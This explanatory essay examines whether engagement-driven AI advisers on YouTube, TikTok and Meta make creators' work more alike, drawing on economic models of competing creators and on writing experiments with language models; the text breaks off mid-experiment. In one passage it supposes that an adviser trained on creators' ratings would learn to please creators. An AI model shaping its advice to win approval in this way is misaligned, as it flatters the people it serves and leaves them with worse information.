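# Do AI advisers that optimize for engagement make creative work more alike?

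## What AI advisers for creators do, and what they are said to cause

An AI adviser for creators is software that suggests what a video maker, writer or musician should make next, or how to change a work in progress. YouTube, TikTok and Meta now build such tools into the apps where people publish their work. The tools rely heavily on engagement, meaning the views, watch time, likes, comments and shares that earlier works collected. The worry is that if many creators take advice based on the same kind of data, their work will become more alike, and that audiences who see little else will come to prefer it. Nobody seems to have tested the whole claim directly by giving an adviser to randomly chosen creators and then tracking both the works on offer and the audience's taste. The available evidence addresses separate parts of the claim.

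### Advisers and recommenders

An adviser is different from a recommender, the system that chooses which works each viewer sees. YouTube's chief executive writes in *From the CEO* (2026) that the company has used AI for years to pick the next video. A recommender sorts works that already exist, so it can fill one person's feed with near-identical cooking videos without making the catalogue less varied. An adviser acts before a work is finished, so any influence it has on the work also affects the catalogue.

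The two systems are connected, because creators get many of their views through the recommender and study their statistics for clues to how it works. Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, complains that YouTube created a black-box algorithm that a whole industry tries to second-guess, and now supplies tools that do part of the guessing. Stout adds that it is still unknown whether those tools have inside knowledge of the algorithm. The connection complicates the evidence, because creators who try to raise their statistics on their own could narrow the range of work in a catalogue without AI, and an adviser's effect is only what it adds to that narrowing.

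### What the tools do

YouTube has the fullest set of AI advice tools, inside YouTube Studio, where creators manage their channels. The Inspiration tab went worldwide in July 2025, according to YouTube's *Creator updates*. It opens with nine video ideas generated from the channel's own data. According to the tab's help page, each idea comes with indicators of audience interest, insights from comments, "prediction signals", and recent videos on the same topic with their makers, views and upload dates. A creator who picks an idea gets an outline, a thumbnail (the still image that viewers click), material for the opening seconds, and titles that draw on similar videos and current trends. A "More like this" button brings up ideas similar to one the creator liked.

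Ask Studio is a chatbot that runs on large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. YouTube (2025) launched it as a "creative partner", and Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube expands AI-powered creative chatbot to all mobile users* that since November 2026 it has been available to everyone who uses the Studio app on Android or iOS. Creators ask it how a video performed, what commenters think of their editing, or what to make next. It answers using the channel's data and public information from YouTube, and YouTube promises that it never accesses another channel's private data. YouTube does not offer it to official artist channels, children's channels or creators under 18, so it does not directly advise on much of the music on the platform.

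Ask Studio also comments on scripts and unpublished videos, using "creative best practices" and historical retention data, which record how long viewers kept watching. A centerpiece of YouTube's September 2026 event was a tool that gives this kind of feedback on pacing, structure and storytelling before a video goes public. *3 ways YouTube is helping news organizations build for the future* (Feldman, 2026) presents the same feedback to newsrooms as a "built-in sounding board". This tool affects creative work more directly than the others do, because acting on a note about pacing changes the video itself, not just packaging such as the title.

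Title and thumbnail tests compare versions the creator supplies instead of proposing new ones. The creator uploads up to three titles, thumbnails or pairs of the two. YouTube shows all the versions at the same time to different viewers for up to two weeks, then gives everyone the version with the largest share of watch time. If no version clearly wins, the one the creator uploaded first stays. Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, are not eligible. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* describes these rules and explains that the test counts watch time instead of clicks because a good title should also keep people from wasting a click on the wrong video.

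The metric a platform uses can change which thumbnail wins. For example, thumbnail A might get ten clicks per 100 people who see it, each followed by one minute of watching, while thumbnail B gets six clicks, each followed by four minutes. A wins on clicks, but B wins on watch time, 24 minutes to ten. A platform that counted clicks would reward lurid thumbnails more often, while one that counts watch time rewards whatever keeps people watching. Either way, the platform judges every channel by the same single metric.

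By September 2025, two years after launch, creators had run more than 15 million of the tests on thumbnails. A year later, Stout reported more than 40 million on titles and thumbnails together. YouTube is now extending the method to opening hooks. It also plans a system, due later in 2026, that monitors thumbnails and automatically replaces those that underperform with better ones. Feldman says "dynamic thumbnails" will show different images to different segments of the audience.

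TikTok's tools draw more on what people are searching for. Its analytics show creators search trends for topics near their existing posts, with keywords, related videos and demographic details, according to Social Media Today's description of screenshots. TikTok (2025) also announced AI Outline, which writes titles, hashtags, hooks and outlines from a prompt or from a highly searched topic the creator selects. *Meta's latest AI tool gives creators a 'brainstorming partner'* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Meta's Creator Assistant analyzes a creator's past posts to help plan future ones.

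### Three meanings of "optimizing for engagement"

People who say these tools optimize for engagement may mean any of three things, and the companies have been open about only two.

An adviser can look up past results, from the creator's own channel or the whole platform, and turn what did well into a suggestion. YouTube's Inspiration tab and Ask Studio, TikTok's trend tips and Meta's assistant all work this way, and all three companies say so. The suggestions lean toward engagement because of the material they are based on, even if the software isn't maximizing anything. A model that reads a list of popular videos and writes a title "based on similar videos and trends" will write something like a popular title.

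A platform can also test versions on live viewers and pick the winner. YouTube has disclosed how its test works, what metric it uses, and that a small control group sees only the default title and thumbnail. The test can choose only among the versions a creator uploads, so if all three thumbnails are unusual, the winner will be too. YouTube encourages creators to upload varied versions, because the test takes longer to find a winner among similar ones. Thumbnails would become more alike if the same kind kept winning on many channels, or if creators all took their candidates from one generator. YouTube now supplies such a generator, though Stout reports that its output follows each channel's existing style.

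Finally, a company can train the adviser's model with engagement as a reward. In reinforcement learning, engineers let a model produce many outputs, score each one, and adjust the model so that the kinds of output that score well become more likely. An adviser's model would write a title, a creator would publish it, and the watch time would become the score. The next title the model wrote, for any creator, would lean slightly further toward whatever held viewers. This version alarms people most because one model would apply what it learned from one channel to all the others, and because it could discover techniques that no human creator had yet tried.

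YouTube, TikTok and Meta do not seem to have said publicly whether they train an adviser this way. YouTube's statements cover data from creators, not audiences. It says it does not use the prompts and feedback that people enter in the Inspiration tab to train the underlying generative models. It does use ratings of Ask Studio's answers to improve its "machine-learning technologies", but those ratings measure whether creators liked the advice. A model that learned from them would get better at pleasing creators, which is a separate problem.

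It is unclear whether the "prediction signals" in YouTube's Inspiration tab mean that the tab optimizes for engagement. Some system forecasts how an idea will do, but YouTube's help page does not explain how. If the software generated many ideas and showed mainly those with strong forecasts, it would steer creators toward engagement even without reward training. Any such filter cannot be strict, because the same page has advice on what to do when an idea shows low audience interest. It is also unclear how much of the adviser's machinery is shared with the recommender. A Social Media Today report on new Inspiration features attributed the suggestions to YouTube's content recommendation AI and called the result "a little derivative". If the report is right about the source, the system that ranks videos also helps suggest which ones to make.

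### The four links of the claim

The full claim is that creators follow the AI's advice, the advice steers many of them in the same direction, the range of available work narrows as a result, and audience taste narrows with it. Any one of these steps can be false even if the others are true.

Whether creators follow the advice depends partly on incentives, which are strong. Stout notes that YouTube is making its Partner Program, through which creators earn money, harder to join just as it releases tools that should make the targets easier to reach. The newsletter writer Zach Bussey lists a dozen things creators must now optimize, and thinks they ignore the new features at their "own peril" (Bussey (2026), *Made On YouTube Recap, Discord Age Verification, Ad Season*). YouTube's standing guidance in *Optimize & evolve* is to "double down on what works".

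These incentives do not show what creators actually do, though. YouTube's figure of more than a million channels a day using its AI creation tools in December 2025 covers every such tool, including those that generate pictures or clips, so it does not measure how many creators took a suggestion about what to make. The 40 million tests are better evidence that creators act on engagement data, but nobody outside YouTube can tell how many channels ran them. The share of suggestions that become published work would settle the matter, but it does not seem to be public.

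Whether the advice steers many creators in the same direction depends on the information it is based on. If a bread channel and a bicycle repair channel each get advice based on their own history, it will steer the baker toward more bread and the mechanic toward more bicycles. Each channel may become more repetitive, but the two will stay different from each other. The Inspiration tab gives a good deal of this kind of advice, including a "channel alignment" note on how an idea fits the creator's earlier videos and what angle the creator could bring to it.

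Other inputs are the same for every creator. The "creative best practices" behind draft feedback presumably differ little between a bread channel and a bicycle channel, so if they favor showing the finished result in the first few seconds, both channels will get that advice. The tools often share an underlying model too. Google's Gemini powers several of the tools that YouTube announced in 2025, according to TheWrap's *Why YouTube’s New AI Tools Are a Game Changer for Creators* (2025). Creators' work therefore seems more likely to converge in form (openings, pacing, the wording of titles) than in subject. The risk of convergence is greater among channels that cover the same subject. Ten bread channels with overlapping audiences will see many of the same "related videos", because that card shows what each channel's viewers have watched over the last 28 days. On TikTok, everyone who picks the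 same highly searched topic gives AI Outline the same starting point.

In its piece on TikTok, Social Media Today wrote that if everyone takes cues from AI there will be a lot of similar content, but that a prompt still leaves room for a creator's own take. The second point is fair, and YouTube similarly urges creators to trust their instincts and to see low audience interest as a chance to introduce a new topic. But neither Social Media Today nor YouTube offers data on how much of that room creators use.

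That a catalogue has narrowed is a statement about a set of works, and here the vocabulary needs care. Homogenization is a fall in the differences between works by different creators. A novelist who writes the same book five times is repetitive, but homogenization takes at least two people. Collective diversity is how different the works in a set are from one another on average. For *n* works, where *d(i, j)* is the distance between work *i* and work *j*, one simple version is

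D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × the sum of d(i, j) over all pairs.

Originality, by contrast, is a property of a single work, and measures how much that work differs from earlier ones. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose three people make cooking videos in a year when the usual video spends 20% of its running time on family stories and the rest on the recipe. An adviser detects that stories hold viewers' attention and recommends that all three creators include more of them.

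| Creator | Stories, without adviser | Distance from the usual 20% | Stories, with adviser | Distance from the usual 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 10 points | 60% | 40 points |
| Ben | 20% | 0 points | 65% | 45 points |
| Chloe | 40% | 20 points | 70% | 50 points |

All three creators have become more original, and Ben, who was going to make the standard video, has moved furthest. But without the adviser the gaps between pairs of creators were 10, 20 and 30 points, an average of 20, and with it they are 5, 5 and 10, an average of about 6.7. Collective diversity has dropped by two thirds. No creator would notice this from their own work, and a judge who compared each video only with last year's would praise them all. The originality also won't last, because by next year the usual video will be the story-heavy one. Real works differ in many ways, and a researcher's choice of measure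 can change the answer, but the arithmetic is the same in any number of dimensions.

Even if creators' work does become more alike, the catalogue need not narrow, because other people can add to it. In a conversation published by YouTube, Ebi Atawodi, its product lead for Studio, describes the purpose of its AI as getting creators over the "blank canvas problem". Some people who get over it would otherwise have published nothing, so their videos add to the catalogue. Platforms also use their rules to discourage similar work. In July 2026, YouTube spelled out that generic, templated content loses the right to earn money.

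Work that nobody makes is harder to count. YouTube's chief executive points out that ASMR (videos of soft, soothing sounds) and footage of other people playing video games were once odd and are now mainstream. An adviser that summarizes past success would have had little reason to propose either one before somebody had tried it, and a live test would have been no help because there was nothing to test. If advisers keep the next odd genre from being made, the loss will not show up as a fall in any data series, at least not for years.

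The last link, that audience taste follows, requires a preference shift, which is a change in what people want rather than a change in what they pick because the options have changed. In the cooking video example, a viewer who wants a plain recipe may sit through the family stories because every video now has them. That viewer's taste hasn't changed, and they would choose a plain recipe if one were available. Another viewer's preferences have changed if, after a year of stories, they come across a plain recipe and find it cold.

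Watch time is the same whether viewers prefer story-heavy videos or watch them because they have few alternatives. The platform records the minutes spent on these videos, and the adviser treats them as a sign of what works and gives the next creators the same suggestion. This loop can continue even if viewers' tastes never change, as long as few creators offer the alternatives that would show the adviser had misread those tastes.

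## What models of competing creators predict

Economists and computer scientists have modeled how creators compete when they choose what to make and a recommender decides who sees it. Most of these models contain no adviser, so they predict how alike creators' work would be without one. In several of them, creators spread out over different kinds of work because they are competing for an audience. For example, a creator who noticed a shortage of plain recipe videos could win viewers by filming some. An adviser can undo this by giving many competitors the same idea at once.

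### Why competing creators specialize

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) represents each viewer and each work as a vector, a list of numbers with one for each feature, such as baking or comedy. A viewer's vector records how much they care about each feature, and a work's vector how much of each it offers. A work's value to a viewer is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. A viewer with tastes (1, 0) cares only about baking, so a video with the vector (0.6, 0.8) is worth 0.6 to them. It is worth 0.8 to a viewer with tastes (0, 1), who cares only about comedy.

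The direction of a work's vector is its genre, and the length is its quality. The recommender shows each viewer the work that is worth most to them. Each creator makes one work, and

profit = number of viewers won − (length of the work's vector)^β.

The exponent β, which is at least 1, sets how steeply costs rise with quality. Doubling the quality of a work doubles its cost if β is 1 and multiplies it by eight if β is 3.

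Suppose there are only the two viewers above. A pure baking video worth 1 to the baking fan has length 1 and costs 1, and so does the equivalent comedy video. A funny baking video worth 1 to both viewers needs the vector (1, 1), which has length 1.41. It costs 1.41 if β is 1, 2 if β is 2, and 2.83 if β is 3. When β is below 2, one funny baking video costs less than two specialized videos, so every creator makes the funny baking video. When β is above 2, it costs more than the two specialized videos, so creators specialize.

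Jagadeesan and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test that works for any number of viewers. They score each possible work of length 1 by raising its value to each viewer to the power β and multiplying the results across viewers. They then average the powered values of several different works for each viewer and multiply those averages across viewers. If no such average beats the best single work, the market has an equilibrium (a state in which no creator could gain by changing plans alone) where everyone makes the same genre. If some average does better, creators make different genres in every equilibrium the paper covers, which are those where all creators draw their works at random from the same distribution. For the two viewers above, the best compromise is worth 0.71 to each, which gives a product of 0.5^β. Averaging a pure baking video and a pure comedy video gives 0.5 for each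 viewer and a product of 0.25. The two products are equal when β is 2.

With two equally large audiences, the threshold for β is 2 / (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between their tastes. It is 2 for audiences with nothing in common (90 degrees), 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees, so creators with similar audiences tend to make similar work. The threshold does not depend on the number of creators, so in this model new creators add no variety if a single genre was already the best choice.

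Under this condition, an AI tool that halved the cost of every video would not change the threshold, which depends only on how steeply costs rise. A tool that made it easy to be good at everything at once would push creators toward a single genre. When all creators make the same genre, competition drives their profit to zero, while specialists can earn a profit because each faces less competition.

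The creators in that model care only about how many viewers they win. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, by Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), creators compete for engagement instead. A creator's payoff from a viewer is the chance that the platform shows that viewer the work, multiplied by how well the work matches the viewer's taste. Each creator has a fixed amount of effort to divide among features, and in equilibrium each puts all of it into one feature. They do this because a better match raises both the chance of reaching the viewer and the engagement that follows, so the payoff grows faster than the effort.

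Creators then have to choose which topic to concentrate on. If each viewer cares about only one topic, and the platform shows works in proportion to how well they match the viewer's interest, creators divide among topics roughly as viewers do. A topic that interests 60% of viewers gets about 60% of creators, because a creator who switched topics would have to share the new topic's viewers with too many others.

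How much creators specialize depends on the recommender. Acharya and colleagues simulated 100 creators using tastes estimated from MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. When the platform chose works almost at random, all 100 creators made the same kind of work. If crowding doesn't reduce a creator's chance of being seen, they gain nothing by avoiding a crowded topic, so everyone makes whatever has the widest appeal. The more strictly the recommender favored works that closely matched users' tastes, the more the creators specialized. When users' interest in different features was very uneven, though, creators ignored some of the least popular ones.

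Chasing engagement does not make creators converge in every market, and models' predictions depend on their assumptions. In an earlier model by Hron and others, cited by Acharya and colleagues, creators compete for exposure and all end up making the same work, aimed at the average taste. But the model closest to the ordinary meaning of engagement predicts specialization, and there is some evidence that advertising incentives led YouTubers to differentiate their videos.

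### When viewers change along with creators

Those models hold viewers' tastes fixed. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lets tastes and works change together. Viewers and creators are again vectors, but all have length 1, so only their direction matters. In each round, the recommender shows every viewer one creator's work. Viewers move a little toward work they like and away from work they dislike. Each creator then moves toward the viewers who liked their work and away from those who didn't. Creators react to feedback without planning ahead or calculating costs, which may be closer to what people do when they read their channel statistics.

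Lin and colleagues proved a result for models in which every creator always has some minimum chance of reaching every viewer, and neither tastes nor works change too fast. From almost any starting point, everyone eventually settles into a single group or into two groups with exactly opposite tastes, however many features there were at the start. This happens because some sequence of recommendations would bring everyone into such groups from almost any position, and the minimum chance means that this sequence always has some probability of occurring. Once the groups have formed, no recommendation can break them up, so given unlimited time the collapse is certain. The proof doesn't establish how long it takes.

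Common ways for platforms to add variety do not prevent the collapse. Showing each viewer a few works chosen at random guarantees each work the minimum chance of being shown that the theorem requires. Rewarding the recommender for showing viewers something unlike what they saw recently also leaves the theorem's conditions in place. In simulations, less personalized recommendations made the collapse happen faster, because creators who reach similar viewers get similar feedback and drift in the same direction.

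In simulations with 50 creators and 100 viewers, Lin and colleagues found that creators' work stayed more varied when each viewer saw only the creators closest to their taste. On a polarization scale where 1 means that all works are either identical or opposite, the score was 1.00 with no restriction, 0.50 when each viewer could see only the ten closest creators, and 0.35 with the closest five. The restriction worked because separate audiences gave creators separate feedback, but individual viewers saw almost no variety.

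The simulations also showed a weakness in the average distance between works, the measure of collective diversity defined earlier. If 50 creators split evenly between two opposite positions, the average distance is about 1.02, compared with roughly 1.4 for positions chosen at random. The measure falls by only about a quarter, even though just two kinds of work are left. In a simulation based on MovieLens ratings, rewarding the recommender for variety raised both the average distance and polarization.

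Lin and colleagues assume that viewers come to like more of what they already like, so their model is not evidence that real viewers do. Polarization fell when they kept some features of viewers' tastes fixed, and it was greater when creators responded to feedback faster. An adviser that turns audience data into suggestions within seconds could plausibly increase polarization, even if it used data only from the creator's own channel.

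### What happens when everyone takes the advice

Suppose that 100 creators serve 10,000 viewers. 6,000 viewers watch only baking, 2,500 only bicycle repair and 1,500 only beekeeping, and the viewers of each topic are split equally among its creators. At the start, 80 creators make baking videos, 15 cover bicycle repair and 5 cover beekeeping. Each baking creator gets 75 views, each bicycle repair creator about 167 and each beekeeping creator 300.

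An adviser that ranks topics by total views will recommend baking, which has 6,000, while one that ranks them by views per creator will recommend beekeeping. The table shows what happens if all 100 creators follow either recommendation.

| Situation | Baking | Bicycles | Beekeeping | Views per creator | Viewers with nothing to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 15 | 5 | 75, 167 and 300 | 0 |
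| All follow total views | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 4,000 |
| All follow views per creator | 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 | 8,500 |
| Creators match the audience | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 | 0 |

Views per creator is a much better guide because it accounts for how crowded each topic is now. The first baker to switch to beekeeping gets 250 views instead of 75. If bakers switched one at a time and the adviser recalculated after each switch, the advice would keep working. After four switches, beekeeping would bring no more views per creator than bicycle repair, so later bakers would divide between the two. The switching would stop at 60, 25 and 15, the split that the model of Acharya and colleagues predicts. But when everyone acts on the same figures at once, the result is disastrous, because the figures don't include the crowding that the switches will cause.

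A field experiment with unemployed workers in Denmark suggests that this can happen outside a model. For *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2023), Altmann, Glenny and colleagues added vacancy information and suggestions of alternative occupations to job seekers' online dashboards. They varied the share of job seekers in each region who got this advice. Where fewer than half received it, recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5–9.5%. (The researchers' summary for IZA World of Labor, *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, gives a gain of more than 5%.) Where more than three quarters received it, recipients did no better than job seekers who got no advice.

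Job seekers differ from video makers in that a vacancy takes only one person, while a topic can support many creators. But the Danish advice was personalized, like much of what YouTube's Inspiration tab offers, and the job seekers who received it still competed with each other. An adviser's early success with a small group of creators could therefore overstate how much it would help a million.

Telling everyone about the crowding may not help either. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave AI agents a choice of two roads and a forecast of what others might do. The agents avoided the less crowded road for 100 rounds because they expected others to take it. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence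 of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents sharing a limited service completed more jobs when they received different numbers than when they all received the same one, although the information was correct in both cases.

Varying the advice would also fix the example. If the adviser picked a topic for each creator at random, with a 60% chance of baking, 25% of bicycles and 15% of beekeeping, there would typically be between 11 and 19 beekeepers. The split would be imperfect, but every viewer would have something to watch. The adviser would need data on the size of each audience, and it would have to send some creators to topics below the top of its list.

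### When everyone shares the same ranking

An adviser can do harm without sending everyone to the same topic. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each can rank the candidates itself or buy a more accurate ranking that is also available to its rival. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can rationally choose the shared ranking and yet make worse hires than if both had used their own judgment.

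The same thing can happen to two creators choosing among three video ideas, one of which will be a hit. They choose in random order, and the second can't take the idea the first chose. Each creator ranks the hit first 60% of the time using their own judgment, and a shared adviser does so 70% of the time. When a creator or the adviser is wrong, the hit is equally likely to be ranked second or third.

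If both creators use their own judgment, the first finds the hit 60% of the time. When the first picks a dud, the second makes a fresh judgment with that dud eliminated and finds the hit 70% of the time, so together they find it with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. If both use the adviser, the first finds the hit 70% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, the second takes its next choice, which is the hit only half the time, so together they find it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

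Neither creator has a reason to stop using the adviser, though. Averaged over going first and second, a creator whose rival uses the adviser has a 42.5% chance of the hit with the adviser and 40.5% without it. If the rival relies on their own judgment, the chances are 50.5% with the adviser and 44% without it. Both therefore use the adviser, and each has a 42.5% chance of the hit, compared with 44% if neither used it.

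The welfare loss here is small, and that may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much overall welfare a hiring market can lose when firms share advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk in such markets. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

Generative tools complicate the picture because they give different answers to the same request. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, assumes that users can make a tool's answers more or less varied but cannot change which answers it considers best. Imagine two creators choosing between an idea worth 3 and an idea worth 2, and splitting the value if they choose the same one. A creator with no competition would always take the better idea. If both do that, each gets 1.5, and a creator who switched would get 2.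 Let *p* be the probability that each of them picks the better idea. In equilibrium the two ideas must pay equally well on average:

3 × (1 − p/2) = 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2), which gives p = 4/5.

Competition has therefore made the creators' choices more varied, but not varied enough. The average total value of the ideas that get made is 3.0 if both creators always choose the better idea, 3.6 in equilibrium, and 3.8 at best, when each picks the better idea only three times in five. Raghavan proved that these features hold generally. More competitors bring more diversity, whereas in the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues the number of creators doesn't affect whether they specialize. Equilibrium is always less diverse than would be best for everyone, but competition never loses more than half of the achievable value.

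Raghavan tested the predictions by having six small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and do best if nobody else gives the same answer. The level of randomness that worked best for the models' answers rose with the number of players. Llama 3.1 was the best model for a single player, giving a valid answer 92% of the time, against 68% for Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better because it could give a wider variety of valid answers. Rewording the prompt, even to ask for something nobody else would think of, changed a model's ranking of answers much less than switching models did.

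Raghavan concludes from this that homogenization is unlikely to last in competitive markets. I am less confident that this holds for advisers, because the argument assumes that creators are worse off when their work is similar and that they notice. If similarity helps, as with a dance challenge that grows when more people copy it, competition does not push creators to make different work. The argument also requires that creators can get different answers. Scattergories players can change models, but a YouTuber who wants advice inside YouTube Studio has only one supplier.

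How much a shared tool costs its users depends on how many of them there are. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, express the cost to one creator as

cost = γ × (1 − e^(−XΔ)).

Here γ is the value of being distinctive, X is the number of other creators using the same model, and Δ measures how much more alike two outputs from the model are than two outputs from people. If Δ were 0.02, a creator would lose 18% of the value of being distinctive when ten others used the model, and 86% when a hundred did. If the model's outputs were no more alike than people's, a creator would lose nothing, however many others used it.

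Azad and Baten then compared three models from 2025 and 2026 with people on short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. All three models produced more similar work than people did. Making the output more random, or prompting the models with 32 different personality profiles, brought its variety closer to that of people's work. The comparison used the models' own outputs, and creators who edit or reject suggestions might end up with more varied work.

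*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about payment. In its model, once all creators can use a generative tool, the mix of works never matches what audiences want unless the tool's own output already does. The platform cannot restore the match by changing how much it pays or the standard a work must meet to earn money.

### Topics that leave no data

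Suppose all 100 creators in the earlier example have followed the advice based on total views. Baking now has 6,000 views, and bicycle repair and beekeeping have none. The adviser's next report will recommend baking even more strongly, because the viewing figures will not include the 4,000 people who have nothing to watch. Advice based on views per creator also fails, because the average can't be calculated for a topic with no creators. Software that treats the missing figure as zero will keep everyone in baking.

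A platform is better placed than its creators to avoid this mistake. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) explains that a work may do badly because nobody wants that kind of thing, because it isn't good enough, or because too many others offer something similar. The platform has data that can separate these causes, which creators often lack. It could tell creators that a topic is crowded, or steer them toward topics where it predicts unmet demand. In the example, its records might show that 1,500 viewers used to watch beekeeping videos. Searches can also reveal demand that no video is meeting, so advice based on searches, such as TikTok's, has an advantage over advice based on views.

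Neither source helps with a genre as new as ASMR once was. *Quality-Variety Tradeoffs in Recommendation Systems on Content Platforms* models a market in which creators decide whether to enter and a few unpredictable hits attract enormous interest. In this model, a recommender that puts more weight on quality can reduce both the variety of creators' work and the number of hits, and viewers may value the platform less as a result.

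## Experiments that give writers AI suggestions

The models of competing creators assume that people act on the advice they get and that a shared adviser affects what they make. Experiments can test both assumptions by randomly choosing which writers get AI suggestions and comparing the finished texts. Nearly all of these experiments use general chat models, which companies train to satisfy the user, not the user's audience. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the effects of shared advice than about the effects of optimizing for engagement.

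### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone. Writers in a second group could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and those in a third could ask for up to five. About 88% of the writers who could ask for an idea did so at least once. Another 600 people then rated the stories for novelty and usefulness without knowing who had had help. Usefulness meant how suitable and publishable a story seemed.

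Stories by writers who were offered five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness. Before starting, every participant took a quick test of creativity, listing ten words as different from one another as possible. Writers who scored low gained 10.7% in novelty and 11.5% in usefulness from the five ideas, while those who scored high gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. They scored each story from 0 to 100 on how close it was to the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases come to about a tenth of the range. The AI groups' stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's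 ideas, which suggests that those ideas made the stories more alike.

This matches the cooking example, in which every creator became more original while collective diversity fell. Doshi and Hauser compare it to a social dilemma because each writer does better with the AI, but writers as a whole produce a narrower range of stories. The writers had little chance of noticing, since they rated their own stories about the same with and without help.

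### What training on approval does

An earlier experiment suggested that the amount of convergence depends on how a company trains its model. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 freelance writers to produce 300 short essays on ten questions, such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, writers completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict the next word in a large body of text. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT further, using reinforcement learning to increase human approval of its responses. With either model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations.

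Writers used GPT-3 and InstructGPT in almost the same way. With either model, they asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted about 70% of them, and the model wrote roughly a third of the final text. But only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the main points of essays on the same question scored 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The difference from writing alone was statistically significant for InstructGPT but not for GPT-3. When Padmakumar and He grouped points that were nearly the same, 94% of the points in the solo essays were unique, compared with 93% for GPT-3 and 88% for InstructGPT.

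The extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT supplied. Its five continuations resembled one another nearly twice as much as GPT-3's, while the phrases writers typed themselves were about equally varied in all three settings.

This contrast bears on engagement because a company could use watch time as the score in place of human approval. In one common version of reinforcement learning, the ideal result is

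new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(score/β),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how firmly training holds the model to its original behavior. Suppose that a base model, asked what schools should teach, gives each of five arguments 20% of the time. Raters score the argument for critical thinking half a point above the other four, and β is 0.25. After training, the model gives that argument 65% of the time and each of the others about 9%. The chance that two writers who each take one suggestion get the same argument rises from 20% to 45%.

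The raters in this example had only a mild preference on average, and some may have preferred another argument. If the score were watch time, the arithmetic would be the same, and the adviser would suggest one option much more often than another that people watched for slightly less time.

Viewers' boredom with repetition could work in creators' favor. A rater usually judges one answer at a time, so the score for critical thinking stays high however often the model repeats the argument. But viewers who have watched ten similar videos may abandon the eleventh. If the company kept retraining its adviser on fresh data, that boredom would lower the score for similar videos, provided viewers had something else to switch to.

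Rewarding approval is only one way that training reduces variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through Olmo 3, a family of models with published versions from every stage of training. They had each version answer the same prompts 16 times, on 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two lines of models first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practiced on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics. A third line went straight from the base model to the last stage.

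| Line of models | Change from imitation | Change from better-or-worse pairs | Change from checkable rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

All the figures are percentages of the base model's diversity. Think lost most of its variety in the first stage, when it imitated worked answers from just two other models, and had little left afterward. Instruct started from that narrowed version of Think, regained some variety by imitating a broader mix of sources, and then lost 23 points in training on better and worse answers. An adviser could therefore become narrow without any engagement reward, by imitating a small set of videos that had done well.

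The short-story results show why a company might not mind losing diversity. The finished Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all the diversity, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. A company that tested its adviser one suggestion at a time would notice the improvement but not the lost diversity. Counting repeated phrases might not reveal the loss either, because the wording of Think's stories became more varied even as their content became more alike.

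### Paying writers to be original

Unlike many creators, the writers in these experiments had little reason to stand out. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether having such a reason makes a difference. In one trial, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In another, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half the writers in each trial could chat freely with GPT-5 mini as they worked, and the other half wrote alone.

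Within each half, the researchers varied the promised reward. They told some writers that they were competing against many others and that the most original entries would earn a bonus. The rest were told that everyone who met a standard of technical quality could earn a bonus. After the writing was over, everyone received the same fixed bonus.

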